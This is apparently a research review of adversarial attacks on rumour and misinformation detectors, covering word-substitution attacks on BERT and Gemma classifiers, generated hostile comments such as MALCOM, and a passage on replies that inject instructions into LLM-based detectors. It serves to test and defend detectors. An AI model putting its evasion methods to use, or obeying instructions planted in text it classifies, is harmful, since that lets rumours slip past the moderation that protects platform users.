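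| BiLSTM | 0.32 (3,150) | 0.62 (154) | 79% → 95% | 986 → 131 |
| BERT | 0.20 (4,425) | 0.39 (174) | 44% → 69% | 774 → 366 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.30 (703) | 0.41 (1,108) | 73% → 93% | 703 → 259 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.21 (977) | 0.44 (202) | 52% → 100% | 977 → 202 |

For three of the classifiers, the best attack needed far fewer queries in the targeted test than in the untargeted one, but part of that drop comes from comparing different attacks. Against BERT, Genetic scored highest in the untargeted test and DeepWordBug in the targeted one. DeepWordBug's own query count fell by only a quarter, from 233 in the untargeted test. The increase for Gemma 2B also depends on which attack is counted as best. Genetic and BERT-ATTACK tied at 0.41 in the targeted test, and BERT-ATTACK needed only 259 queries.

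The difference is still large when the attack method is the same. Averaged over the four classifiers, BERT-ATTACK changed 62% of verdicts in the untargeted test and 89% in the targeted one, and its queries fell from 860 to 240. Its targeted average was 85% for hyperpartisan articles, 84% for propaganda and 76% for false claims, so by this measure detected rumours were the easiest of the four kinds of text to get past a classifier. Rumours scored below the others only because their similarity ratings were low.

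If detected rumours are this easy to change, most of the resistance in the untargeted test must come from the other threads. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) reports 136 rumours and 279 non-rumours among the 415 threads, which is enough for a rough calculation.

BERT-ATTACK changed 44% of the BERT classifier's verdicts, or about 182. The paper doesn't give the number of rumours the classifier had detected, but an F-score of 0.75 implies at least 82 of the 136. The attack changed the verdicts on 69% of the detected rumours, which is between 57 and 94 threads. The other 88 to 125 changes were among the remaining threads, a rate of 32% to 38%. For Gemma 7B, the same calculation gives a rate of 29% to 41% among the remaining threads, compared with 100% among the detected rumours.

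Nearly all the remaining threads are non-rumours, and the rest are rumours that the classifier missed. The classifier had already wrongly flagged some of the non-rumours, and those labels were probably easy to change. Correctly labelled non-rumours may therefore have been even harder to change than these rates suggest.

There are several possible reasons. About two thirds of the data are non-rumours, so a classifier may favour that label when the evidence is unclear. The non-rumour threads in this event are also much longer, so the test provides little evidence about rumours with long threads. Another possible reason is that misspelling a telling word can remove a sign that a thread is a rumour but seldom creates one. Against BERT, DeepWordBug's character changes altered the verdict on 56% of detected rumours but on only about 7% to 15% of the other threads.

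The untargeted result is therefore mainly evidence that these attacks had trouble getting ordinary threads flagged as rumours. It is a poor guide to how easily someone could hide a rumour, which is the main concern for most misinformation filters.

### Larger models are not reliably safer

BiLSTM, the smallest classifier, was the easiest to attack in most comparisons. Among the other three, larger models were often more vulnerable. Gemma 7B was more vulnerable than BERT by the widest margin in fact checking, where the best targeted score was 0.52 against Gemma 7B and 0.41 against BERT, or 27% higher for Gemma 7B. For rumours, the scores were closer, at 0.44 for Gemma 7B and 0.39 for BERT. For hyperpartisan news, BERT was more vulnerable, with a score of 0.57 compared with 0.31 for Gemma 7B.

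For rumours, the models' robustness ranking depends on the type of attack. BERT-ATTACK, which replaces words, changed the verdict on 69% of detected rumours for BERT, 93% for Gemma 2B and 100% for Gemma 7B. With DeepWordBug, which misspells words, the order is reversed, at 56%, 35% and 31%. The Gemma models may handle misspelled words better, or their tokens may preserve more of a damaged word. Testing with only one of these attacks would lead to the wrong conclusion about how model size affects robustness.

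Przybyła and colleagues do not settle the cause. The models differed in training as well as size. To save computing power, the team trained the Gemma models by adjusting a small set of added values and storing numbers less precisely. Much stronger models have appeared since 2024, and a team that adopts one can't assume it is more or less robust than BERT.

### Reading the altered threads

A high similarity rating doesn't guarantee that an altered thread still spreads the same rumour, so Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring texts in each task from BERT-ATTACK's untargeted attacks on BiLSTM. In 8 of the 20 threads, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. They counted these as failed attacks, and found five in fact checking, one in hyperpartisan news and none in propaganda.

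Of the other 12 threads, five kept the same meaning, two had only grammatical changes, and three had small changes of meaning. In the remaining two, only unimportant sentences changed. One of the small changes of meaning turned cartoons "shared in solidarity" into cartoons "held in friendship", which is awkward but makes nearly the same claim.

The paper attributes the failures to the way threads are written. A news article repeats its message, so changing one word rarely affects the overall message. Replies in a thread seldom repeat the claim and often drift off the subject, so changing a single word in the source post can change what the whole thread is about.

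These were the 20 best threads by score, and lower-ranked ones were probably worse. The share of verdicts changed therefore overstates how many attacks would help someone spread a rumour. In some cases the classifier may even have been right to change its verdict, because the altered post no longer contained the rumour. The check covered only untargeted attacks on the weakest classifier, so its results can't be used to correct the 89% figure for detected rumours. Testers need to read a sample of their own results, preferably a random one.

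### Stronger attacks on the same threads

In 2024, CheckThat!, an annual series of competitions on misinformation detection, invited teams to improve on these attacks. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the six entries. The teams attacked the same 415 rumour threads, again with unlimited queries and access to the classifier's scores. The competition kept the BiLSTM and BERT classifiers and added RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. The organisers had trained RoBERTa partly on examples from BERT-ATTACK to make it harder to fool. All the attacks were untargeted.

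| Attack on rumour threads | BiLSTM | BERT | RoBERTa, trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK (for comparison) | 0.29; 79% changed; 986 queries | 0.18; 44%; 774 | 0.17; 41%; 952 |
| OpenFact | 0.84; 95%; queries not reported | 0.65; 78%; not reported | 0.55; 71%; not reported |
| BeamAttack | 0.83; 100%; 3,832 | 0.59; 80%; 10,619 | 0.54; 87%; 15,458 |
| TurQUaz | 0.39; 67%; 277 | 0.22; 38%; 418 | 0.17; 28%; 466 |
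| SINAI | 0.14; 17%; 141 | 0.12; 14%; 143 | 0.09; 10%; 149 |

OpenFact, the entry by Lewoniewski and colleagues, won the competition overall. On rumour threads, it replaced words with close neighbours among word vectors adjusted to keep synonyms together. If that failed, it ran TextFooler. The two weaker entries in the table mostly changed characters. SINAI replaced letters with lookalikes, and TurQUaz also split words.

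BeamAttack, introduced in *TextTrojaners at CheckThat! 2024* (Guzman Piedrahita, Fazla and Krauter, 2024), came second. It was designed to avoid a weakness of BERT-ATTACK, which fixes each replacement before choosing the next. BeamAttack keeps several partly altered versions and develops the most promising ones. It can also delete a word, or leave it unchanged if no replacement helps. Of the versions that change the verdict, it chooses the one with the highest BLEURT score. BODEGA also uses BLEURT to rate how well meaning is preserved, so part of BeamAttack's high score may come from selecting versions by the same measure.

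The best score against BERT rose from 0.20 in the original study to 0.65. The share of changed verdicts rose from 46% to 78%, and the rating for meaning from 0.45 to 0.86, so slightly more than half of the improvement came from higher ratings. Better-chosen words received far higher ratings on the same tweets, which weakens the idea that informal language makes good word changes impossible.

The non-rumours also proved much less resistant than they had seemed. OpenFact's 78% is about 324 of the 415 threads. Even if those included all 136 rumours, OpenFact must also have changed the detector's decision on at least 188 of the 279 non-rumours, or 67%. For BeamAttack against RoBERTa, the minimum is 81%. The earlier attacks on non-rumours had failed largely because they didn't search well enough.

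The number of queries rose along with the success rates. BeamAttack needed an average of 15,458 queries per thread against RoBERTa, and the organisers recommend limiting access to a classifier as a first line of defence. An extended study, *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), tested another way to choose which words to change, based on LIME, a method for explaining a model's individual decisions. This improved the attack's results for news and fact checking against models like BERT, but required many more queries.

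The winning attacks did much worse with human judges than on BLEURT. The organisers took 100 successful examples from each team's attack on RoBERTa in the fact-checking task and had at least two people judge each one. The two attacks with the best automatic scores, OpenFact's and BeamAttack's, ranked lowest, preserving the original meaning in only 11% and 7% of their examples, compared with 99% for SINAI's.

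These percentages don't transfer directly to threads. Changing a year or a name in a short factual claim changes the answer, whereas a thread has other sentences that may carry the message. Lewoniewski and colleagues make this point about their own results. They judged that only about 15% of a sample of altered sentences fully preserved the meaning, but their texts had six sentences on average, most of them unchanged. Still, the altered sentence in a thread may be the one that states the rumour. The human check included no threads, so the ratings of 0.86 and above remain unconfirmed.

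### An attacker who learns from practice

The attacks described so far start afresh with each thread. *Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) introduced XARELLO, which learns from earlier attempts which changes tend to work on a particular classifier. It is trained by reinforcement learning. Each time it replaces a word, it receives a reward based on how far the classifier's score moves in the desired direction. After training, it attacks the 415 threads without learning any further.

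| Untargeted attack on rumour threads | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.29; 79% changed; 986 queries | 0.18; 44%; 774 | 0.30; 73%; 703 |
| XARELLO without practice | 0.24; 54%; 618 | 0.15; 33%; 764 | 0.23; 43%; 666 |
| XARELLO with practice | 0.65; 97%; 84 | 0.23; 44%; 632 | 0.31; 49%; 539 |

Practice helped XARELLO a lot against BiLSTM but much less against the other two. Against Gemma, XARELLO changed fewer verdicts than BERT-ATTACK and scored slightly higher only because its word changes received better ratings. Przybyła and colleagues note that threads are hard for XARELLO because a successful attack often needs more word changes than the practice phase allows.

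The figure of 84 queries per thread also excludes the queries XARELLO made during training. It trained for 20 rounds on 1,670 threads, with up to 25 changes to each thread per round. That comes to as many as 835,000 queries before the first real attack, not counting those on threads used to monitor progress. The training threads were also about the Charlie Hebdo attack, the same event as the test threads. A persistent group could reuse the trained attacker many times, but only if the platform left its classifier unchanged in the meantime.

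### Fifty queries per thread

A platform would probably block an account long before it submitted thousands of versions of the same text. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, therefore limited attacks to 50 queries per text, based on estimates that social media sites let a user post 10 to 100 times a day. The work appeared at EMNLP, a major language processing conference, in November 2025.

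The query limit severely weakens BERT-ATTACK, which uses about one query per word to find the influential words. Rumour threads in this data average 320 words, so the attack usually reaches the limit before it has replaced any words.

The team's own attack, TREPAT, uses a language model to reword short fragments of the text. The simple version submits these rewordings unchanged. The full version breaks them into smaller changes and tries combinations, keeping the five most promising texts at each stage. The table gives the share of verdicts that each attack changed within 50 queries.

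| Attack on rumour threads | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 6% | 5% | 7% | 7% |
| BeamAttack | 3% | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| TREPAT, simple | 29% | 17% | 22% | 22% |
| TREPAT, full | 21% | 14% | 18% | 18% |

The full version changed fewer verdicts but stayed closer to the original wording, and its BODEGA scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.18. Two linguists compared successful TREPAT examples with those of the best rival attack. For rumour threads, they judged that TREPAT's version preserved meaning better in 69% of the cases where they had a preference. The comparison doesn't measure what share of TREPAT's altered threads would still work as rumours.

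Limiting the number of queries an attacker can make helps protect a detector. BeamAttack changed 80% of BERT's verdicts with unlimited queries and 4% with a limit of 50. However, the team had reduced BeamAttack's settings for the limited test and thinks the attack could be tuned further.

But the low rates in the table don't show that rumour detection is robust at 50 queries, because these attacks were also untargeted. The 17% for BERT is 71 threads, and if all of them were rumours, TREPAT would have changed the verdict on 52% of the 136 rumours in the set. The corresponding upper limit for BiLSTM is 88%. The true figures may be far lower, but verdicts on detected rumours were much easier to change in the original study, so the obvious next experiment is a targeted test with a query limit.

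TREPAT's test is easier for an attacker than real conditions in some ways and harder in others. The attack sees a numerical score after every query and can reword other people's replies, neither of which a real user could do. But the final tests used a language model with 7 billion parameters, and attackers now have access to far more capable ones. These might help less than expected, because Przybyła and colleagues found that no single model was best across their four tasks, and that language models often replaced crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms that didn't fit the text.

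*Toward a Safer Web* (2025) also criticises attacks that depend on the detector's scores and ignore query limits. It proposes attacks that translate a text, summarise it or turn it into a multiple-choice question, and receive only the detector's verdict as feedback. Testers can reproduce this condition in BODEGA by hiding the score from the attack.

Rewording posts also tests less of a newer detector than of a BERT classifier. Wei and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey that when a language model acts as the judge, an attacker can exploit weaknesses in its judgement or its output as well as change its input. If the detector works as an agent, an attacker can also target its searches, tools and memory. BODEGA's Gemma models were ordinary classifiers that returned a label and a score, so its results don't show how well those other parts would resist attack.

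## Testing with added replies

An outsider who can't edit other people's replies can still add new ones. *MALCOM* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020) was the first full study of this attack. Its system writes comments under news stories and rumour threads to change a detector's classification. It succeeded about 90% of the time on items that had no genuine comments yet. Researchers know much less about threads that already have genuine comments, and many newer tests, including some on language models, have the same gap.

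### How MALCOM writes comments

MALCOM is a text generator that first learns to imitate real comments, given the item they respond to. Le and colleagues then train it against a second network, which learns to distinguish its comments from real ones, and they penalise comments that stray from the subject of the item's title. At the same time, a detector scores each item with the generated comment attached, and the training adjusts the generator so that its comments push the score towards the label the attacker wants. Without the parts that enforce style and relevance, the comments soon became more effective but worse written, and the generator ended up repeating a few words.

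The attacker never queries the detector under attack. The generator learns against a surrogate model, a recurrent neural network that reads comments in order, and the attacker posts the generated comments under items that other detectors classify. The attacker benefits a lot from the assumption that the surrogate and the other detectors learn from the same training data. Le and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that reliable labels are scarce, so everyone relies on the same public fact-checks. They also describe a plain 90/10 split between training and test data, without holding out an event as BODEGA does, so the generator had probably seen other threads about the same events.

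After cleaning, the PHEME data had 5,476 threads with just under ten replies each. GossipCop had 4,792 celebrity stories with about 24 comments each. The table gives the PHEME results for detectors that the generator had not trained against. "Success" is the share of items labelled real (non-rumours in PHEME) among those the detector should otherwise have classified correctly.

| Detector | How it uses replies | Baseline | Copied comment | MALCOM |
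|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | reads them in order | 51% | 78% | 89% |
| CNN | encodes each one and averages | 50% | 77% | 89% |
| CSI, text only | reads them in order, ignores the source post | 61% | 82% | 89% |
| TextCNN | averages their vectors, then encodes the average | 54% | 72% | 89% |
| dEFEND | attention between source post and replies | 54% | 64% | 76% |

On GossipCop, MALCOM got fake items labelled real in 88% to 96% of cases. When it attacked the same network it had trained against, the rates were 97% on PHEME and 98% on GossipCop. With full access to the detector, it also got real items labelled fake 95% of the time on PHEME and 92% on GossipCop.

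All the figures in the table come from what Le and colleagues call the most optimistic scenario, in which the item has just appeared and nobody has commented. In the bridge thread, that is the moment before Ana asks her question. The attacker's reply is then the only one, so a detector that averages replies has nothing to average it with. The results for the CNN and TextCNN therefore can't show whether averaging protects a thread.

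Le and colleagues don't define the baseline column, but it probably shows how often the detector chose "real" without a purposeful attack. A version of the generator trained only to imitate comments, with no detector to guide it, still "succeeded" 52% of the time on PHEME, which supports this reading. If this reading is right, MALCOM changed between 47% and 79% of the verdicts that weren't already "real". That is still a serious weakness, but it is well below 89%. A tester can avoid the problem by counting only rumours that the detector catches immediately before the attack.

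### When people have already commented

Le and colleagues ran one test with genuine comments present, on GossipCop only. The detector received up to 20 existing comments, and the attacker added hostile ones in proportion. When the hostile comments equalled 40% of the existing ones, MALCOM's success rate stayed at 80% or more. The strongest rival attack needed as many hostile comments as genuine ones to match that rate. These figures are for an attacker with full access to the detector.

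If a thread has 20 genuine comments and a test adds 40% as many hostile ones, the eight added comments make up 29% of the resulting 28. Researchers reporting such tests should specify whether they calculate the percentage from the genuine comments or from the total.

For comparison, if a detector simply averaged comment scores, with a threshold of 0.5 and each hostile comment scoring 0, eight hostile comments would flip any item whose 20 genuine comments averaged less than 0.7. The 20-post thread used earlier would take 13. The attack would therefore also have an 80% success rate against averaging if four items in five had genuine comments averaging below 0.7. That is plausible here, because the detector under attack classified only 70% of GossipCop items correctly and many of its verdicts must have been close. The result therefore suggests that the genuine comments put most items only slightly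 above the threshold, and is not evidence that MALCOM needs fewer comments than averaging predicts.

Two features of the detector complicate the comparison. It reads the story as well as the comments, and the attacker can't alter the story, which should have made the attack harder. But the detector is a recurrent network, and such networks often give the most recent inputs more influence. Because the attack adds its eight comments after the genuine ones, they may have had more influence than they would if all comments counted equally.

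When the ratio of hostile to genuine comments was above 40%, MALCOM's success rate against detectors it had not trained on kept rising as the number of existing comments grew. Under an average, only the ratio should matter. One possible reason for the rise is that a comment written for one detector doesn't always work on another, so an attacker who posts eight comments depends less on any single one than an attacker who posts two.

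Nobody seems to have repeated this test on PHEME. Its threads had fewer than ten replies on average after cleaning, so four hostile replies would make up 40%.

### Genuine comments from other stories

The "copied comment" column in the table shows the results of a much simpler attack, which Le and colleagues call CopyCat. It picks a random comment from a training item that is on a similar subject and has the label the attacker wants, then posts it unchanged. CopyCat succeeded in 64% to 82% of cases on PHEME without generating text or having access to a detector. After the same adjustment for the baseline, it changed about 22% to 55% of the remaining verdicts. An attacker can therefore achieve much of MALCOM's success without specially written comments, because many detectors have learned that certain kinds of comment appear under real stories, and adding any comment of those kinds helps the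 attack.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fake News Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*, presented in 2024 and followed by a journal version in 2025, Koren, Underwood and colleagues chose the comments to copy less randomly. They first measured each comment's influence, defined as the change in the detector's confidence when that comment is added to an article with no others. From articles with the opposite label to the target, they then chose comments that shifted the detector's confidence in the direction the attack needed, and added just one to the target. Some of the comments matched the target's subject and others were generic.

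Koren and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it turns a correct verdict into a wrong one. MALCOM's measure also starts from items that the detector should classify correctly, but it counts an attack as successful whenever the final verdict is the label the attacker wants. The chosen comments matched or beat both CopyCat and MALCOM in nearly all cases on GossipCop and PolitiFact, even when the attacker chose them with a surrogate model. Comments on the same subject worked particularly well for making fake news pass as real. The attack was also more effective on articles with no initial comments, though Koren and colleagues point out that the detectors are already less accurate on these articles.

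The least accurate detector in their study, a TextCNN with 69% accuracy, was the easiest to fool. RoBERTa and dEFEND had similar accuracy, above 80%, but dEFEND was harder to fool. dEFEND also did best on PHEME in the MALCOM study, which might suggest that its attention mechanism protects it. On GossipCop, however, MALCOM fooled dEFEND 91% of the time and TextCNN 88%, so the ranking depends on the data.

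The latest work in this line, *A New Attack Surface* (Ahmed and Spezzano, 2026), combines both approaches. It uses a method for explaining a detector's decisions to find the words that most affect those decisions, and has a language model write natural comments around them. The paper reports higher success rates than the earlier attacks achieved on the same three detectors.

### Comments written without seeing the detector

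Attackers without a surrogate model may ask a language model for comments. Wan, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Risk of Evidence Pollution for Malicious Social Text Detection*, come closest to testing this on threads. Their ten datasets include PHEME, Twitter15, Twitter16 and RumorEval, which comes from a competition on rumours. They changed the comments in 13 ways. The simplest were removing half of the comments and repeating one comment five times. In the others, a small language model, Mistral-7B, reworded the existing comments or wrote five new ones, for example to support the post or make it look normal. None of these methods used feedback from a detector.

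The damage was much smaller than in the MALCOM study. With generated comments added, the three specialised detectors lost at most 14.4% of their original performance, averaged over the ten datasets, and BERT and DeBERTa, two general language models trained for the task, lost at most 11.8%. In *CogniDir*, Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025) report a loss of more than 18% for an earlier detector tested with misleading comments from language models.

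A 14% fall in performance isn't comparable with an 89% success rate. Wan and colleagues measure performance over all items, including those where the new comments push the verdict towards the correct answer, whereas an attack success rate counts only changes in the direction the attacker wants. The lack of feedback probably matters too, because a comment that persuades a person may not change a particular network's verdict.

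Repeating one comment five times was surprisingly effective. It reduced the accuracy of HYPHEN, one of the specialised detectors, by 8.1%, more than any of the generated comments did. It reduced dEFEND's accuracy by 10.1%, close to the 11.4% from the most damaging generated comments. An attacker may therefore gain little from writing clever comments if the detector doesn't discount copies.

The same study's results raise the question of whether a detector should read replies at all. On PHEME, BERT's accuracy was 86.4% with comments and 87.2% without them, and DeBERTa's was 81.5% with comments and 82.4% without. Across the four rumour datasets, comments improved BERT's accuracy only on RumorEval and DeBERTa's only on Twitter15, by 0.3 points. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so they don't show that comments reduce accuracy. But a team with results like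 these lets strangers add to its detector's input for almost no gain in accuracy. It should run the detector on source posts alone before testing any attack, and if accuracy hardly changes, leaving out the replies is the easiest defence.

### Filters for hostile comments

Le and colleagues tested a filter that makes no assumptions about the attack. It removes a comment if more than one word looks misspelt or if the comment is clearly further from the article's subject than the title is. The filter worked well against attacks that alter words or characters, cutting the success of two of them by about two thirds. MALCOM still had the highest success rate of all the attacks, because its training had rewarded clean, relevant writing.

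The filter's spelling check alone also removed about a third of the real comments that CopyCat had selected, since people write carelessly on social media. If a filter removes seven of the 20 posts in the earlier example, the attacker needs only eight hostile replies instead of 13, provided that they pass the filter. A filter makes a thread easier to flip if it removes a larger share of the genuine replies than of the hostile ones. Anyone testing a filter should therefore report how many genuine replies it removes, and then repeat the attack on what remains.

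People don't reliably catch MALCOM's comments either. Le and colleagues showed comments written for PHEME threads to over 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers correctly judged whether a machine had written a comment 61% of the time. When shown a machine-written comment beside a human one, they identified the machine-written one 54% of the time. Neither result differs significantly from guessing. But the 61% figure is based on only 46 answers, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 75%, and people may do noticeably better than chance.

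Software trained to recognise machine-written comments has a mixed record:

| Filter | Result |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on MALCOM's comments, using 91 language features (Le and colleagues) | 68% accuracy |
| Detection of synthetic comments, as reported by Koren and colleagues | 99% accuracy |
| Two general detectors of machine text, no training on the attack (Wan and colleagues) | average AUC of 0.74 and 0.80 |
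| DeBERTa trained on the same kinds of comment (Wan and colleagues) | average AUC above 0.99 |

AUC is the chance that a filter ranks a random machine-written comment as more suspicious than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A filter tends to do very well on the attack it was trained to detect and much worse on others. When Wan and colleagues trained DeBERTa on newly generated comments and tested it on reworded ones, its average score dropped to about 68 out of 100. They suspect that the general detectors do badly because comments are short.

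Even a weak filter lowers the ratio of hostile to genuine comments. Le and colleagues estimate that their filter would remove about 70% of MALCOM's comments and 30% of the human ones. If an attacker adds 20 hostile comments to 20 genuine ones, six hostile and 14 genuine comments survive, a ratio of 43%. This is still about the ratio at which MALCOM succeeded 80% of the time.

Filters for machine text have a more basic limit because many honest people now use language models to write, and attackers can copy text written by people. These filters don't protect against CopyCat or the comments chosen by Koren and colleagues, because people wrote those comments. A duplicate filter could catch them only if it also searched other threads.

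### When a language model reads the thread

A language model that reads a whole thread doesn't combine replies in any fixed way, so the averaging formula may be of little use. A single reply could in principle decide the verdict by giving the model an instruction, claiming that everybody agrees, or adding a convincing detail. There is little direct evidence on threads. Wei and colleagues note in their survey that research on language models as the vulnerable part of a detector is limited but growing.

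Wan and colleagues tested two models that received posts and comments in a prompt, Mistral-7B and ChatGPT. Altering the comments had no consistent effect, with accuracy between 97% and 105% of its original value depending on the method. This is weak evidence of robustness because the models were poor detectors to begin with. With comments, ChatGPT classified 35.5% of PHEME threads correctly and Mistral 65.1%. If a model gets little useful information from comments, altering them will do little to reduce its accuracy. Both models are also old, so we can infer almost nothing about current ones from these results.

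**Instructions in a reply.** No published experiment seems to test whether a single reply phrased as an instruction to the model changes its verdict on a thread. The nearest work, *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (2026), concerns accounts instead of conversations. It studies attacks that insert text into a profile to make a language model drop its task of spotting bots. In both cases, a stranger controls text that the model has to read. A thread also contains posts by other people, but they may not help much, because if a model follows an instruction, it hardly matters whether four or forty genuine replies surround it. Additional posts offer the least protection against this attack, so a team that uses a language model should test it separately, with only one hostile reply.

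Several studies show that models follow an apparent majority. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) added false statements that most people favoured a wrong answer, and the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, fell sharply. On factual questions, reasoning models resisted better than ordinary ones. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) varied how many other participants committed to an answer and counted harmful and helpful changes of answer separately. Models gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. If that also holds for threads, a hostile reply would mislead a detector more easily than a correction like Ben's would set it right.

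Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how repeating a false claim affects whether models accept it. The claims appeared in news reports and were about invented people, so the models had no prior knowledge of them. The table gives the share of the 80 claims that each model accepted.

| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 10 copies | 3 different wordings | 3 copies, with a note that they share one source |
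|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4, 14 billion parameters | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

For the two small models, three copies of a report had a much larger effect than one, but ten copies had less effect than three. Part of phi4's drop came from answers that exceeded the length limit. Llama accepted 71% of the claims when three outlets carried the copies and none when a single outlet carried them all. The equivalent in a thread would be copies posted by three accounts instead of one, but nobody has tested that.

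Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that handled copied reports well, and it did so only when given a note that the reports had one source. It then rejected or declined to judge every claim. Without the note, it accepted all the claims when the three reports were worded differently. An attacker can easily reword copies, and the classifier will seldom have such a note.

In a simulated stream of news, showing the model only one report from each group of copies cut the share of copied lies it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of true claims it accepted by at most 4.2 points. But standard text matching failed to link any of 600 copies that language models had reworded. Merging duplicates is also riskier for replies than for news reports, because two strangers who both write "source?" under a post have expressed doubt independently, and a filter that merges their replies discards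 one of those doubts.

These experiments probably overstate the danger to a busy thread, because no report in them contradicted the false claim. When the claims contradicted facts the models had learned, three copies led phi4 to accept the claim only 24% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 16%. Models have less of this protection with breaking news, because the events happened after they were trained.

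*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) used real rumours from six Twitter events. Its attack selects true fragments and arranges them in a short feed so that the reader infers a claim that appears in no single post. In one example, a feed included posts that a police officer was present when an attack began and, later, that he had died. The model concluded that he was the first victim. Twelve of the 14 models tested accepted more than 65% of the rumours. Some of these rumours may have been true, but the posts didn't establish them.

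A majority vote among five runs still accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, and a further model that reviewed the feed and all five reports accepted 58% to 70%. The five runs read the same posts and tended to make the same mistake, so their votes were far from independent. Detectors in which copies of one model debate a thread may have the same weakness.

A smaller experiment with six open models is the most relevant to an attacker who can add only one reply. In each feed, Hu and colleagues identified the post that, shown alone, most increased the model's belief in the rumour. Deleting that post reversed 15.5% of the verdicts, compared with 4.8% for a random post. They then inserted the same kind of post into feeds of ordinary reporting on the same event. Belief in the rumour rose by an average of only 0.08 in log-odds, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 52%, and the true effect could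 easily be zero. A post that is persuasive in a feed built around it may therefore do very little among genuine posts. However, the inserted posts came from feeds designed to work as a whole, and a reply written for an existing thread might do better.

Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the claim and warns the model if none does. It improved accuracy by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. But 61% of comparable feeds about non-rumours had no directly supporting post either, so the monitor will often warn about accurate claims too.

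### What to vary in a test

Judging by the published tests, the main things to vary are the number of genuine replies, the share of hostile replies and the time at which the hostile replies arrive. For comparison with the test results, the table shows the predicted number of hostile replies needed to flip a detector that averages reply scores, assuming a threshold of 0.5 and a score of 0 for each hostile reply.

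| Genuine replies | Average score 0.6 | Average score 0.7 | Average score 0.8 | Average score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 20 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| 100 | 21 | 41 | 61 | 81 |

The number of genuine replies should range from zero, to allow comparison with MALCOM, to at least the length of a typical thread on the platform. The simplest way to do this is to cut long threads to different lengths, so that the rumour stays the same. If a tester compares naturally short threads with naturally long ones, differences in subject and popularity will affect the result.

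Tests need to vary the number of hostile replies separately from their share of the thread. Adding five hostile replies to ten genuine ones should shift an average over the replies as much as adding ten to 20. If the predicted label flips more often in the longer thread, the number matters as well as the share. If one hostile reply flips the label as often as ten do, the cause is more likely to be a single dominant post or, in a language model, an instruction that the model followed. Each setting also needs a control that replaces the hostile replies with the same number of ordinary ones, taken from threads with the same label as the target. Otherwise the test may measure only the effect of making a thread longer, which is a real risk with the augmented PHEME data.

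To measure the effect of arrival time, the tester can place the same hostile replies before, among and after the genuine ones. A detector that averages all replies gives the same verdict on the complete thread in all three cases, so if another detector's verdict changes, its design favours early or late replies.

The test should also run the detector several times as the thread grows, because the effect of an early attack can fade. Suppose a detector averages the scores of the replies and flags a rumour when the average exceeds 0.5. If five genuine replies score 0.8 each and an attacker adds four that score 0, the average falls to 0.44 and the detector misses the rumour. If more genuine replies arrive with the same score, the seventh brings the average back above 0.5. Whether the attack did any harm then depends on what the platform did in the meantime, so the test should record each wrong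 verdict and how long it lasted.

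## Testing with replies placed at chosen points in the tree

When a detector averages all the replies, a hostile reply's position in the tree does not affect the result. Position can matter in a graph neural network, which computes each post's vector partly from the vectors of the posts linked to it. An attacker can therefore exploit a reply's position as well as its wording. In one published experiment, adding up to 50 replies to each rumour cut a network's accuracy on Weibo threads from 92% to 49%.

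### How position affects influence

Suppose a hostile account adds a sixth post to the thread about the Mill Street bridge. Ana, Ben, Dev and the hostile account have answered the source post, and Cleo has answered Ben. A simple graph network starts with a score for each post. In each of two layers, it replaces each post's score with the average of that score and the scores of the posts linked to it. It then averages the six final scores to reach a verdict.

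In this network the source post has 30% of the weight, Ben's post has 19% and each of the others has about 13%, whereas a plain average would give each post 17%. The source post has the most weight because its score enters five averages in the first layer (its own and those of the four posts that answer it), while the score of Ana's post enters only two.

Well-connected posts are therefore attractive targets, but a reply to one doesn't have the same influence as the post itself. The table compares three positions for the hostile reply. The last column assumes a network that passes information only upwards, from replies to the posts they answer, as one half of Bi-GCN does.

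| Hostile reply answers | Its share of the verdict in the simple network | Its share of the source post's vector after one upward layer |
|---|---|---|
| The source post | 12.6% | 20% |
| Ben | 12.5% | 0% |
| Cleo | 13.4% | 0% |

In the simple network, a reply's position hardly affects its weight. The reply to Cleo has slightly more weight because fewer neighbours dilute it. In the upward network, only direct replies reach the source post in the first layer, so only they can alter the copy of the source post's vector that Bi-GCN attaches to every post before the final average. A reply to Ben or Cleo still contributes to the rest of that average. Real networks learn which information to pass on, so these shares only illustrate the mechanism.

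The direction of the links also matters. Cui and Jia (2025), in *Propagation Tree Is Not Deep*, found that their own network was less accurate when information could flow both ways along each link. They suspect that the direct replies mix with one another through the source post and lose what made them distinct. The same mixing would spread information from a hostile reply to every other direct reply within two layers.

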